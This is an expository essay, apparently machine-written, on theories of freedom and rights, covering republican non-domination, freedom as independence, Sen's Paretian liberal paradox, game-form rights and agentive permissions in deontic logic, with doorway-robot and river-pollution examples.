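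Dowding and van Hees suggest a different remedy. They would include the intentions of those who impose a constraint in the description of the constraint. The same closed door might then restrict someone's freedom or not, depending on why somebody closed it. In *Counterfactual success again* (2008), they explain that they want a conception of freedom that will eventually allow comparisons between groups and societies. Even an indirect dependence of freedom on people's desires could distort these comparisons. If rulers blocked only what people wanted to do, a population that had given up its ambitions would count as freer than an ambitious one under the same rulers.

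A test of intention also has difficulties. If j goes through the door because it has an errand on the other side, it does not intend to stop i, but i is still blocked. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, criticises Dowding and van Hees's argument for intentions and proposes counting every constraint for which some agent is morally responsible. He argues that people can show disrespect by restricting others out of indifference as well as on purpose. His test would count a trolley that a careless worker left in front of the door. Braham thinks his own four-person example is a problem for such views, but does not explain how. One difficulty is that when b, c and d all refuse, each can truthfully say that answering differently would have changed nothing.

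### From actual to possible prevention

If j always waits out of courtesy, Braham's measure gives i the maximum freedom to pass. Philip Pettit, the leading defender of the *republican* conception of freedom, would object that i gets through only because of j's goodwill. His usual example is slavery. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) describes how Pettit uses the case of the "lucky slave", whom a kind master leaves alone but who is still a slave, to reject the idea that freedom is simply non-interference.

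Pettit concludes that freedom requires *non-domination*. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* quotes him as requiring the "robust absence" of interference, which has to hold across variations in what we want to do and in what others want us to do. Only arbitrary interference counts, meaning interference by people who are not forced to respect the interests of those affected. Pettit's standard example is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him. The ropes make Ulysses unfree to steer towards the sirens on the pure negative account, but not on Pettit's, because the crew are acting on Ulysses' own instructions.

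Christian List and Laura Valentini proposed a third conception in 2016. *Freedom as independence* keeps Pettit's robustness but drops the condition that the interference be arbitrary. The three definitions differ in which possible worlds they cover and in which kinds of prevention they count:

- *Pure negative freedom*: in the actual world, nobody would prevent i from doing φ if i tried.
- *Non-domination*: in every relevant possible world, nobody would arbitrarily prevent i from doing φ if i tried.
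- *Independence*: in every relevant possible world, nobody would prevent i from doing φ if i tried, whether arbitrarily or not.

"Nobody" here covers coalitions as well as individuals. The relevant worlds always include the actual one and differ mainly in what people want. Moen, following List, defines each *socially possible world* by one combination of everybody's preferences.

Robot i is not robustly free to pass, however often j waits, because in some relevant worlds j prefers to go and i would collide with it. If the relevant worlds include every preference that j could have, and so every action that it could take, i is robustly free only to do what it can ensure, such as avoiding a collision. Braham notes that non-domination fits into his framework as the special case in which no coalition could prevent the agent from acting. Freedom in this sense implies freedom in the ordinary negative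 sense, but not vice versa.

Pettit supports robustness with an argument that parallels Berlin's: if slaves cannot free themselves by wanting less, they should not be able to free themselves by flattering their masters either. Liberals reply that their own theory already explains what is wrong with the flatterer's position. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) set out this reply in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. On this view, people's freedom depends on which combinations of actions they can perform, as well as on which single actions are open to them. A slave who has to flatter the master can take a nap and flatter him, but cannot take a nap and insult him. Liberals also count possible interference in proportion to its probability, and a slave is usually much more likely than other people to suffer interference later. The two sides still disagree about interference that is possible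 but very improbable, which republicans count in full and liberals hardly count at all.

List and Valentini side with the republicans on this point because they want a definition of freedom to fit ordinary language and to count every actual or possible constraint that needs justification as a source of unfreedom. A slave can demand that a kind master justify his power, so they call the slave unfree to do anything. A convict can demand a justification for being in prison, even under a law that the citizens control, so they call the convict unfree too. In their view, the pure negative account is wrong about the slave, and Pettit's is wrong about the convict.

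Their proposal covers the remaining combination when definitions are classified by whether they are robust and whether they are *moralised*. In a moralised definition, whether a constraint counts depends on whether it is justified.

| | Not robust | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Not moralised** | Pure negative freedom | Freedom as independence |
| **Moralised** | Robert Nozick's view, which counts only constraints that are unjust by libertarian standards | Non-domination |

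Pettit resists being placed in the bottom row. He now writes of "uncontrolled" rather than "arbitrary" interference, and whether someone controls an interference sounds like a question of fact. Carter and Shnayderman reply that he means control that all citizens share equally, rather than each person's control over what happens to them. They conclude that the change does not solve the problem.

### The impossibility objection

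Critics of robust freedom argue that nobody could ever have it. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent is robustly free to do φ only if, in every relevant world, nobody would prevent it from doing φ if it tried.
2. For almost any φ, there are other people who have the means to prevent it, if necessary by acting together.
3. A world in which those people decide to use their means is relevant, however improbable it is.

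It follows that there is almost nothing that anyone is robustly free to do.

Robot i is free to avoid a collision only because the game form gives j just two actions, so this case is not a clear counterexample to the second premise. In a fuller description, j might be able to push i into the doorway, or an engineer might be able to take over i's controls. Braham observes that an action belongs in an agent's set only if the agent is already free to perform it, so any game form presupposes some freedoms. Game theory therefore cannot settle the second premise, which is a claim about what people can actually do to one another and is hard to deny for most everyday actions.

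The objection needs a further step to count against non-domination. On Pettit's account, a person who can interfere only at the risk of punishment does not dominate anyone, so the critic must identify a group strong enough to escape punishment. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the citizens themselves are such a group. They must have the power to resist their government to be free from its domination, but that would also give them the power to dominate any individual among them. This version of the objection is often called the coalition problem.

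The argument against freedom as independence does not need this step, because List and Valentini count interference whether or not it is punished. Carter and Shnayderman argue that this makes List and Valentini's conception far more vulnerable than Pettit's. A stranger could stab anyone walking down a street, a driver could run over a pedestrian, and a waiter could poison a customer. Dead people cannot do anything, so each of these possibilities takes away all of the victim's future actions. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is free to do anything.

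They rewrite a passage in which List and Valentini argue that a slave is not free to take a nap, since napping depends on the master's approval. They replace the slave with an ordinary man named Mark, and the master with his wife, who could easily stab him as he falls asleep. The same reasoning then implies that Mark is not free to nap. It also implies that he is no freer than a slave whose master does interfere, or than a man whose wife is about to stab him, because he has no freedom left to lose.

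List and Valentini restrict the relevant worlds to "nearby" ones, but this does not rescue their account. Mark's wife need only decide to stab him, so the stabbing happens in a world very close to ours, even though it is improbable. List and Valentini could count that world as distant because of her affection for him or her fear of prison. But then they would also have to count as distant a world in which a devoted master turns on his slave. The kind master is their main reason for choosing possibility over probability, so they cannot easily dismiss the stabbing while keeping the master's case.

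Carter and Shnayderman consider the reply that the law permits the master, but not the wife, to interfere. They answer that this abandons List and Valentini's own standard, since Mark could also demand a justification for being exposed to such dangers. A pedestrian could similarly ask why a crossing has no barriers, and a good answer is that the risk is low and barriers would cost a lot. Even if only permitted interference counted, everyone would still be unfree in countless ways. For example, Mark's wife may get to the bathroom before him, and his neighbour may mow the lawn while he is trying to nap.

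They also object that, under freedom as independence, the powers in the US Patriot Act (an example List and Valentini themselves use) reduce everyone's freedom equally. But a middle-class Christian in rural South Dakota is much less likely to be their target than a young Muslim from Pakistan studying nuclear physics in the United States, and only an account that uses probabilities can reflect this difference.

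### Restricting the relevant worlds

Republicans usually answer the objection by rejecting its third premise. Pettit holds that power somebody already has makes others unfree merely because it could be used, while power somebody might acquire matters only if it is sufficiently likely to come about. A robot already standing at the doorway has actual power over whether i passes. A gang of robots that might form to blockade the site has only potential power, and Pettit can set it aside as too unlikely to form.

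This leaves the cases where a single agent already has the means. Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby throughout the 1990s. The general never threatened anyone, and hardly anyone knew of him. Gaus thought it absurd that everybody became freer on the day the general gave up the missiles. Some republicans have replied that domination requires a social relationship, in which people take one another into account when deciding what to do. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this reply, because someone can dominate people by manipulating their options without their knowledge, and accepts that the general makes others less free.

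The paper argues that this conclusion is less absurd if robustness is treated as a test of institutions. The general's missiles are a sign that weapons controls failed and that no international body was tracking old warheads, and both faults could be repaired. The paper treats OPEC's market power in the same way. Republicans can then use improbable threats to find faults in institutions, but this largely concedes the objection as a claim about how free people are now. The paper also acknowledges that the more firmly institutions entrench protection, the fewer political choices citizens have left. This is a problem for republicans, who hold that a state dominates its citizens if they do not control it.

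Another reply is to require less protection. Moen reports that Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett accept that perfect law enforcement is impossible, but read Pettit as saying that people are free if punishment is likely enough that they have no good reason to be anxious about interference. Pettit admits that he cannot say exactly how likely that is. Moen concludes that the requirement is too vague for anyone to prove it impossible, and also too vague to make clear what republican freedom is. Such a threshold also relies on the probabilities that republicans had criticised liberals for using, which removes much of the original disagreement.

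### Scope and robustness

Moen's own diagnosis uses two dimensions. The *scope* of a conception of freedom is the range of interference that it counts as making people unfree, and its *robustness* is the range of socially possible worlds in which it requires that interference to be absent. Pure negative freedom has maximal scope and minimal robustness. Non-domination has less scope, since it ignores interference that the affected person controls, but more robustness. Moen argues that every conception must trade scope against robustness, because protecting people from interference requires interfering with those who might attack them.

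Suppose the site manager installs a lock that keeps j out of the doorway until i is through. Robot i is now robustly free to pass, but j is no longer free to go. A republican could say that the lock makes nobody unfree if it serves interests that both robots' owners share and the owners control how it works. List and Valentini cannot say this, because they count every kind of interference as a restriction of freedom. Moen concludes that freedom as independence demands both the absence of interference and the interference needed to secure it, and is therefore impossible. He makes an exception for people like Robinson Crusoe, whom nobody else can reach, and for a dictator who has made everyone else powerless.

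This conclusion seems too strong for particular actions. If the site had two doors, each with a lock that admitted only one of the robots, both robots would be robustly free to pass through their own doors. The locks would make each robot unfree to use the other's door, which List and Valentini would have to count as a loss, but of a different freedom. The trade-off shows only that agents cannot all be robustly free to do everything. To show that they cannot be robustly free to do anything, Moen needs his further claim that no protection is effective in every socially possible world. That claim is close to the second premise of the impossibility objection, and whether it is true depends on how effective the locks are.

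List and Valentini also suggest that independence could come in degrees, depending on the number of worlds in which nobody interferes. Carter and Shnayderman reply that people cannot have even a low degree of independence, because murder is so easy in so many nearby worlds. Moen considers balancing protection against the number of actions that people can perform, and finds that this amounts to measuring overall pure negative freedom. That measure counts the combinations of actions that nobody would stop a person from performing, so protection can increase freedom even though it is a form of interference. A lock that briefly keeps j out of the doorway takes one action away from j, but it may leave both robots with more courses of action overall if they would otherwise have kept colliding.

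## Freedom as a right to settle part of the outcome

Negative freedom depends on what other agents would do if somebody tried to act. Economists who study *social choice*, or how to derive a group's decision from its members' preferences, instead approach freedom by asking which matters each person may settle alone, even if everybody else would prefer another result.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) took up the common objection that majority voting is illiberal. He held that society should leave some choices to you, such as whether your walls are white or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours have a preference. He formalised this idea as a condition and proved that even a very weak version conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences.

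### Sen's theorem

The theorem concerns rules that take everybody's preferences over *social states* and produce one social ranking. A social state is a complete description of how things stand for everyone. Sen asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- *Unrestricted preferences*: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking places x above y.
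- *Minimal liberty*: at least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of states. A person is decisive over x and y if the social ranking of the two always agrees with that person's own strict preference, whichever way it goes.

No rule meets all three. Sen's example has two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and thinks it a waste if nobody does. The contradiction takes three steps:

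1. "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Prude reads, so Prude is decisive between them. He prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Lewd is decisive between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" for the same reason, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto condition "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

The ranking is now circular, as Econlib notes in its account of the example. Whichever state society picks, another ranks above it.

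The general proof works the same way. Suppose i is decisive over x and y, j is decisive over v and w, and the four states are distinct. Let i rank them w, x, y, v from best to worst, and let j rank them y, v, w, x. Then i's right places x above y, and j's right places v above w. Both prefer y to v and w to x, so the Pareto condition adds those two rankings. This creates a cycle, with x above y, y above v, v above w, and w above x. If the two pairs share one state, a shorter cycle like the one in the book example is enough. If the pairs are identical, the two rights conflict whenever i and j rank the two states in opposite orders.

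According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can arise even when people are allowed to describe and understand the same events differently. Some theorists had hoped that allowing this would soften the conflict.

### Choosing a shirt

Sen's condition defines rights by preferences and results, so a person has a right over two states if society's choice between them follows that person's preference. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) argue in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that this definition is better suited to a planner who distributes goods than to people who run their own lives. If there is only one copy of the book, Prude and Lewd cannot each decide independently whether to read it, so somebody has to allocate it. Rights to choose one's religion, diet or clothes are instead rights to act, which several people can exercise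 at once.

Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura published an example in 1992 that shows that the two ideas differ. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Each cell below gives person 1's ranking of the result, then person 2's.

| | 2 wears white | 2 wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| **1 wears white** | 1st, 3rd | 3rd, 1st |
| **1 wears blue** | 4th, 2nd | 2nd, 4th |

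Two people each choose a white or blue shirt. Person 1 wants the shirts to match, and person 2 wants them to differ. They dress at the same time, knowing nothing of each other's tastes, and each chooses the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. For both, white risks their third-best outcome and blue risks their worst, so both wear white. But person 2 would have preferred to wear blue while person 1 wore white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in person 2's shirt. If person 2's right means being decisive over that pair of outcomes, someone has violated it, even though person 2 could have worn either shirt and chose white.

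If each had optimistically chosen the shirt that could lead to the best result, person 1 would have worn white and person 2 blue, and person 1 would then have wished for the blue shirt. In every combination, at least one person regrets the choice. The game has the structure of Matching Pennies, and Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, identifies it with the first of two paradoxes that Gibbard published in 1974. If each person is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's own shirt, the contradiction arises even without the Pareto condition.

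The doorway game gives the same result. After a collision, i would rather have waited, so Sen's condition fails for i even though nothing stopped i from waiting.

Pattanaik and Xu trace the difficulty to the word "any" in Sen's condition. A decisive person's preference between two states must prevail in the choice from any set of states that includes both. Suppose person 1 owns only a white shirt and person 2 knows it. Only two states are then possible, and person 2 in effect chooses between them and gets the preferred one. The conflict arises only when that preference must still prevail after other states become possible, as they do when person 1 buys a blue shirt. A sensible planner might be consistent in this way, but there is no reason to expect separate decisions to combine into consistent choices. The shirt example also shows that the result can change when people become bolder, even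 if everyone's preferences and options stay the same, and a rule that computes the social choice from preferences and options alone cannot account for that change.

### Rights as admissible strategies

Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that rights should not enter the social ranking. People exercise their rights as they please, which fixes some features of the world, and any collective choice concerns what is left. Peter Gärdenfors (1981), Robert Sugden (1985) and then Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed this idea by defining a right, without reference to preferences, as a set of *admissible strategies* in a game form, the strategies that the rules allow. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, call this the procedural approach.

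Under this definition, the right to choose one's shirt means that each person may admissibly choose white or blue and ends up wearing the shirt they chose. In the terms used for ability, person 1 is alpha-effective for "1 wears white" and for "1 wears blue", and likewise for person 2. If both choose white, neither has violated anything.

The order of dressing matters, however, as the order of moving does at the doorway. Peleg points out that if person 2 dressed after seeing person 1, person 2 could make sure the shirts match, which is more than choosing the colour of one's own shirt.

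An effectivity function can also omit differences that matter between sets of rules. McQuillin and Sugden imagine a mine owner and an unemployed worker. Under one set of rules, a contract of employment settles whether the worker attends church, and only the two together can change it. Under the other, the worker decides whether to attend church, employed or not. Both sets of rules give the same effectivity function, because under either one the worker alone can stay unemployed and choose whether to attend church, the owner alone can refuse to hire, and the two together can bring about any combination of employment and church attendance. But only the first set lets the worker sign away the freedom of worship. McQuillin and Sugden propose a richer kind of game to record this difference, one that specifies what people can still do after a coalition has acted.

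According to *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006), by 2006 most researchers on the question preferred game forms to Sen's framework, though others, including Sen, disputed this preference.

### Liberties and claims

Calling a strategy admissible for someone does not settle what others must do about it. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, distinguished two relations that lawyers had both called rights. A person has a *liberty* to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A person has a *claim* against someone else if that other person owes them a duty to act, or to refrain from acting, in a certain way. A liberty alone puts no duty on anyone else, so others may also be at liberty to interfere.

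If the site has no rules about the doorway, each robot has a liberty to go, so robot j breaches nothing by going at the same moment and blocking robot i. If i has a claim against j that j keep clear, Go is inadmissible for j. But a claim alone is not enough either. If each robot had a claim that the other wait, each would have a duty to wait, and neither could pass without breaching it. A useful right to pass combines i's liberty to go with i's claim that j wait, and the two robots cannot both hold such a right at the same time. Somebody has to decide in advance whose turn it is, which is one purpose of a social law.

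Pattanaik and Xu similarly distinguish freedom from rights. Warlords in a collapsing state may be free to kill, but nobody has a duty to let them. A right can also give others a duty to act. If a lender has the right to demand repayment of $50 and does so, the borrower must pay, whatever the borrower's reasons for not wanting to.

Reasons matter more for other rights. An employer may dismiss a worker for laziness but not for being a Muslim, so a game form cannot capture the worker's right by simply allowing or forbidding dismissal. Pattanaik and Xu instead judge the employer's whole strategy. Suppose the worker chooses between Hinduism and Islam, and the employer then decides whether to dismiss the worker. Dismissing the worker in either case is admissible, as is keeping the worker in either case, but dismissing only a Hindu or only a Muslim is not. This distinction works formally, but applying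 it requires knowing what the employer would have done had the worker chosen the other religion, which cannot be inferred from a single dismissal.

They also doubt that every use of an inadmissible strategy violates somebody's right. In their example, a new law allows women to go out unescorted and forbids husbands from punishing them for it. One husband intends to punish his wife anyway, and she stays at home. They hold that he has violated her right if she would have gone out without the threat. If she would have stayed at home anyway, they see only a potential violation, which would become actual if her preferences changed.

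This verdict fits what a court would probably say about damages. But the husband's plan is the same in both cases, so on this view whether he violates her right depends directly on what she wants. A wife who had learned not to want to go out would have nothing to complain of, which is very close to the liberation by adaptation that Berlin objected to. It seems better to say that in both cases the husband's plan denies her the protection the law promised, and that it harms her further when it keeps her at home.

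### Free choices that everyone regrets

The procedural definition removes the contradiction in Sen's theorem, because a right no longer determines any part of the social ranking, but it does not guarantee that free choices lead to a result that satisfies the Pareto condition. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) stresses that the definition's proponents never claimed to have resolved the paradox. *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) identifies which properties of a game form bring the conflict back under various notions of equilibrium.

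We can see how this happens by giving Prude and Lewd a copy of the book each. Each can now decide for himself whether to read, which adds a fourth state, in which both read it. Suppose Prude likes that state least and Lewd likes it most, and that they rank the other three as before. Prude's payoff comes first.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Prude does not read** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

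Prude gets more by not reading the book, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd gets more by reading it, whatever Prude does. So Lewd reads it and Prude does not, and each gets 1, although both would get 2 if Prude read it and Lewd did not. These are the payoffs of Apt's Prisoner's Dilemma, with Prude cooperating by reading and Lewd by not reading. Peleg notes that the shirt game form also becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma under suitable preferences, which is Gibbard's second paradox.

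The state that both men prefer is available to them, but they miss it because of how each uses his right. Nobody's rights have been violated, and nobody has made a mistake. In Sen's version, the trouble was that a rule had to rank the states in a circle, which no rule has to do here.

An obvious remedy is a contract in which Prude promises to read and Lewd promises not to. Gibbard held that people may bargain their rights away, and both men would gain from this bargain. But each would also gain by breaking it, so somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and that Lewd was not. A liberal might think this supervision worse than the inefficiency. The contract also requires the rights to be alienable, like the worker's freedom of worship under the first set of rules at the mine.

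Sen made a different reply to the procedural approach. Somebody has to decide which strategies are admissible, and he thought this decision would bring back considerations about results. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote in 1992. Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. If the railway lets the smoker smoke freely, the non-smoker's best response is to leave. If it requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and the air stays clean. Both rules define valid game forms, and nothing in the idea of a game form favours one over the other.

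Sen seems to be right about this, since it is hard to see how anyone could choose between the two rules without considering how smoke affects people who have to breathe it. But this does not show that a right consists in decisiveness, because the reasons for conferring a right can concern results even if the right itself concerns actions. Suzumura and Yoshihara accept this distinction and model it in two stages. People first choose a game form, judging each one together with the result it would produce, and then play it. They also identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can select a game form that is liberal in their sense and has an efficient equilibrium.

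Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, examines another of Sen's complaints, that the procedural approach does not allow trade-offs between violations of rights. If rights only limit what each person may do, it is unclear how they could justify one small breach that would prevent several serious ones.

### The republican version

Freedom as non-domination, which must hold however other people's preferences vary, is connected to Sen's theorem. Christian List first showed this in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) and developed it in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2005). His possible worlds are again combinations of preferences, and a *constitution* assigns a social ranking to each. Let F(i, x, y) mean that the social ranking of x and y agrees with i's preference. List's liberal freedom requires only that F(i, x, y) hold in the actual world, while his republican freedom requires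 □F(i, x, y).

If every combination of preferences is possible, □F(i, x, y) is exactly Sen's decisiveness, so no constitution can give two people republican freedom over even one pair of options each and also satisfy the Pareto condition in every world. A legislature could still consistently *prescribe* both these freedoms and the Pareto condition by counting as impermissible the worlds in which people's preferences make them conflict, as Prude's and Lewd's do. But those worlds would still be possible, and republican freedom requires a guarantee that holds in every possible world.

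List considers several ways out of the conflict. Republicans could give up the Pareto condition, which is easy if it stands for economic efficiency but much harder if it expresses respect for interests that everybody avows. They could hope that citizens do not meddle in each other's affairs, since the conflict disappears if preferences are tolerant enough, but it is hard to see which institutions could ensure that. Or they could settle for making the worlds where the conflict arises improbable. List doubts that this would satisfy them, because people's freedom would again depend on what others happened to want.

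The shirt example counts against List's formula as much as against Sen's. Even if nobody could ever stop two people from choosing their own shirts, they fail to satisfy □F, since in some worlds one of them wears white and would rather have worn blue. Republicans could also avoid the contradiction by requiring instead that certain actions be open to a person in every world, which is closer to how Pettit describes freedom. But they would still face the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constitution that protects Prude's and Lewd's choices in every world protects them even in the worlds where both men end up worse off than they need be. A liberal who considers only the actual world faces this problem only if people actually have such preferences.

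## What a permission covers: some actions or all, sure results or possible ones

A set of rules can give each agent a list of permitted actions, as the procedural account of rights does with its admissible strategies. People usually describe a result instead, saying that a child may have some fruit, or that a factory may discharge waste as long as the fish survive. Several actions normally fit such a description, and the speaker may mean that at least one of them is permitted or that all of them are. When other agents also affect the result, the speaker may mean only the actions that guarantee it, or any action that leaves it possible. People who agree on the list of permitted actions can still disagree about which of these meanings a statement has.

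### At least one way, or every way

Kanger's constant d, for "all normative demands are met", can express the difference between "at least one" and "all":

- *Weak permission*: ◇(d ∧ p). It is possible that p is true and all normative demands are met.
- *Strong permission*: □(p → d). Necessarily, if p is true, all normative demands are met.

Weak permission is the permission of standard deontic logic. In *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, Shi (2024) credits the strong definition to Johan van Benthem, who published a complete set of axioms for strong permission and obligation in 1979. Under the site's rule against collisions, "robot i waits" is permitted in both senses, but "robot i goes" is permitted only in the weak sense, because the robots collide in one of the cases where i goes.

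If a statement is weakly permitted, so is anything that follows from it. A child who eats an apple without breaking a rule also eats an apple or drinks alcohol without breaking a rule, so a permission to eat an apple implies a permission to eat an apple or drink alcohol. This is *Ross's paradox*, after the philosopher Alf Ross. A similar problem arises without "or". In *Contextual Permission*, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994) point out that under the weak definition, a permission to fire a gun while aiming in the air implies a permission to fire a gun.

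A child who hears "you may eat an apple or drink alcohol" will take it as an offer of either, even if one could defend these conclusions as true but misleading because there is a permitted way to make each of them true. Georg Henrik von Wright gave the example "you may work or relax", which normally leaves the choice to the person addressed. Logicians call this *free choice permission* and express it by the principle that P(p ∨ q) implies both Pp and Pq. Weak permission does not satisfy the principle, because "the child may eat an apple or a banana" is true in the weak sense even if only the apple is allowed.

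Strong permission satisfies it. If the child breaks no rule in any case of eating an apple or a banana, then the child breaks no rule in any case of eating an apple, and the same goes for bananas. Strong permission carries over from a description to every more specific one, whereas weak permission carries over to every more general one. Strong permission also blocks Ross's paradox, because the fact that eating an apple never breaks a rule implies nothing about alcohol.

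No single notion of permission can allow both inferences. If one did, a permission to eat an apple would imply a permission to eat an apple or steal a car, and free choice would then yield a permission to steal a car. As Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy (2015) note in *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions*, everything would be permitted as soon as anything was. Von Wright concluded in 1968 that each inference is valid for a different concept of permission.

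Ordinary speech seems to use both concepts. *Permission in Non-Monotonic Normative Reasoning* (Dong, 2017) contrasts "Detectives may go by bus or boat", which normally offers a choice, with "Detectives may go by bus or boat – but I forget which", which does not. Some linguists think listeners infer the free choice from the speaker's decision to phrase the permission that way, while others treat it as part of the sentence's meaning. Either way, the word "may" does not settle which kind of permission a rule grants.

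(Some writers use "strong permission" for a permission that an authority has explicitly granted, as opposed to the mere absence of a prohibition. This is a separate distinction, since an authority can explicitly permit something that is acceptable only when done in certain ways.)

### The factory and the fish

These definitions do not mention agents. Shi adds agents to them, using an example about a river. A small factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and a large factory is being built downstream. If the two together dump more than 100 grams a day, the fish die.

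If the large factory dumps 20 grams, the total cannot exceed 80, so the fish survive whatever the upstream factory does. Dumping 20 grams therefore *ensures* their survival. Dumping 60 grams only *admits* it, because the fish then survive only if the upstream factory dumps no more than 40. Any amount up to 40 grams ensures survival, and any amount up to 100 admits it.

Suppose the city permits the large factory to dump any amount as long as the fish are not killed. This could mean either of two things:

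- Every amount that admits survival is permitted, so the factory may dump up to 100 grams.
- Every amount that ensures survival is permitted, so the factory may dump up to 40 grams.

Under the first reading, the large factory could dump 90 grams and comply with the regulation, but the fish could still die because the upstream factory dumped 20. Under the second, the fish are safe as long as the large factory complies.

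Both readings are strong permissions because each covers every amount of a certain kind. The weak versions come from a contract that sets a minimum. If the factory must dump at least 30 grams, the contract rules out some harmless amounts, such as 20, but still permits some that ensure survival, such as 35. If the minimum is 50 grams, no permitted amount ensures survival, but some admit it.

The city's regulation also sets a limit, which neither strong permission does by itself. "Every amount that ensures survival is permitted" would still be true if the city permitted every amount. The limit of 40 grams comes from the words "as long as", which forbid everything else. To express that limit, and so protect the fish, one has to add that no permitted amount can result in their death.

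### Four truth conditions

In Shi's general model, each agent has a set of available actions in each state, and a non-empty subset of them is permitted. Every combination of the agents' actions leads to at least one next state, and the system is *deterministic* if every combination leads to exactly one. An action of agent a *ensures* φ if φ is true in every next state that could follow when a performs it, and *admits* φ if φ is true in at least one of those states.

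| Permission | True when | In STIT | In ATL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, to admit (WA) | some permitted action of a admits φ | ◇(dₐ ∧ ¬XSTITₐ ¬φ) | ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X(dₐ ∧ φ) |
| Weak, to ensure (WE) | some permitted action of a ensures φ | ◇(dₐ ∧ XSTITₐ φ) | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(dₐ ∧ φ) |
| Strong, to ensure (SE) | every action of a that ensures φ is permitted | □(XSTITₐ φ → dₐ) | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X¬(φ → dₐ) |
| Strong, to admit (SA) | every action of a that admits φ is permitted | □(¬XSTITₐ ¬φ → dₐ) | ¬⟨⟨N⟩⟩X¬(φ → dₐ) |

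In the STIT column, dₐ means that a's present action is permitted, and XSTITₐ φ means that a, by this action, sees to it that φ is true at the next moment. The formulas have the same form as the two definitions with d, with p replaced by "a sees to it that φ" or "a does not see to it that φ is false".

ATL describes states and cannot refer to the action that led to one, so Shi replaces each state with several copies that record which agents have just acted permissibly. The constant dₐ is true in the copies where agent a has just acted permissibly. If the system is not deterministic, Shi adds an agent called Nature to determine the outcome. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xφ means that a alone can guarantee φ in the next state, and ⟨⟨N⟩⟩Xφ means that all the agents together can. In this translation, permissions to ensure and permissions to admit differ only in whether a acts alone or with everyone's cooperation.

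The doorway game shows how the four differ. The table covers two results, "no collision" and "robot i passes", under various rules for i.

| Result | i's permitted actions | WA | WE | SE | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Wait | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No collision | Go | yes | no | no | no |
| No collision | Go, Wait | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot i passes | Wait | no | no | yes | no |
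| Robot i passes | Go, Wait | yes | no | yes | yes |

An action that ensures a result also admits it, because every combination of actions has some outcome. So a weak permission to ensure implies a weak permission to admit. For strong permissions, the implication is reversed, because if every action that admits the result is permitted, so is every action that ensures it. The strong permission to admit is therefore the broadest.

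This broad permission causes problems when several agents have it. If each robot may perform any action that admits "no collision", both may go, and they can then collide without either breaking a rule. If each may perform only actions that ensure "no collision", both must wait, and neither ever gets through. This problem does not appear in the factory example because the regulation applies to only one factory.

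The fourth row of the table is also odd. Robot i may only wait, yet it has a strong permission to ensure that it passes. No action of i's ensures this, so it is trivially true that every such action is permitted. One of Shi's rules of inference has similar consequences. Robot i is permitted to wait, which ensures there is no collision. By this rule, every action by which j ensures a collision is permitted, because j has no such action.

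### Why none of the four is redundant

With one agent and a deterministic system, each action leads to exactly one next state, so an action ensures a result if and only if it admits that result. The four permissions then reduce to two, one weak and one strong. These remain distinct because the weak one holds when some action leading to the result is permitted, while the strong one holds when every such action is permitted.

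Shi proves that, with two or more agents, none of the four can be defined from the other three. This holds even though ensuring and admitting are definable from each other, since an action ensures φ exactly when it does not admit the opposite of φ. If we try to use this equivalence to define WE by denying that some permitted action admits the opposite of φ, we get "every permitted action ensures φ", whereas WE requires only that some permitted action does.

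The proof for WA uses a system with two agents and three states, in which a statement p is true in only one state. Shi shows that every formula without WA is true in exactly the states where p is true, exactly the states where p is false, all three states, or none. The formula "a has a permitted action that admits p" is true in the state where p is true and in one of the others, so no formula without WA is equivalent to it. Shi proves the other three results with similar small systems. The proofs also work for a single agent whose actions have uncertain effects, because chance can take the place of the second agent.

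A program can check such permissions quickly. To check whether agent a has a weak permission to ensure φ in some state, it starts with all of a's available actions, goes through the possible transitions, and removes each action that can lead to a state where φ is false. The remaining actions ensure φ. The program then checks whether any of them is permitted or, for the strong permission to ensure, whether all of them are. The running time for a formula is at most proportional to the formula's length multiplied by the total number of states, transitions and available actions.

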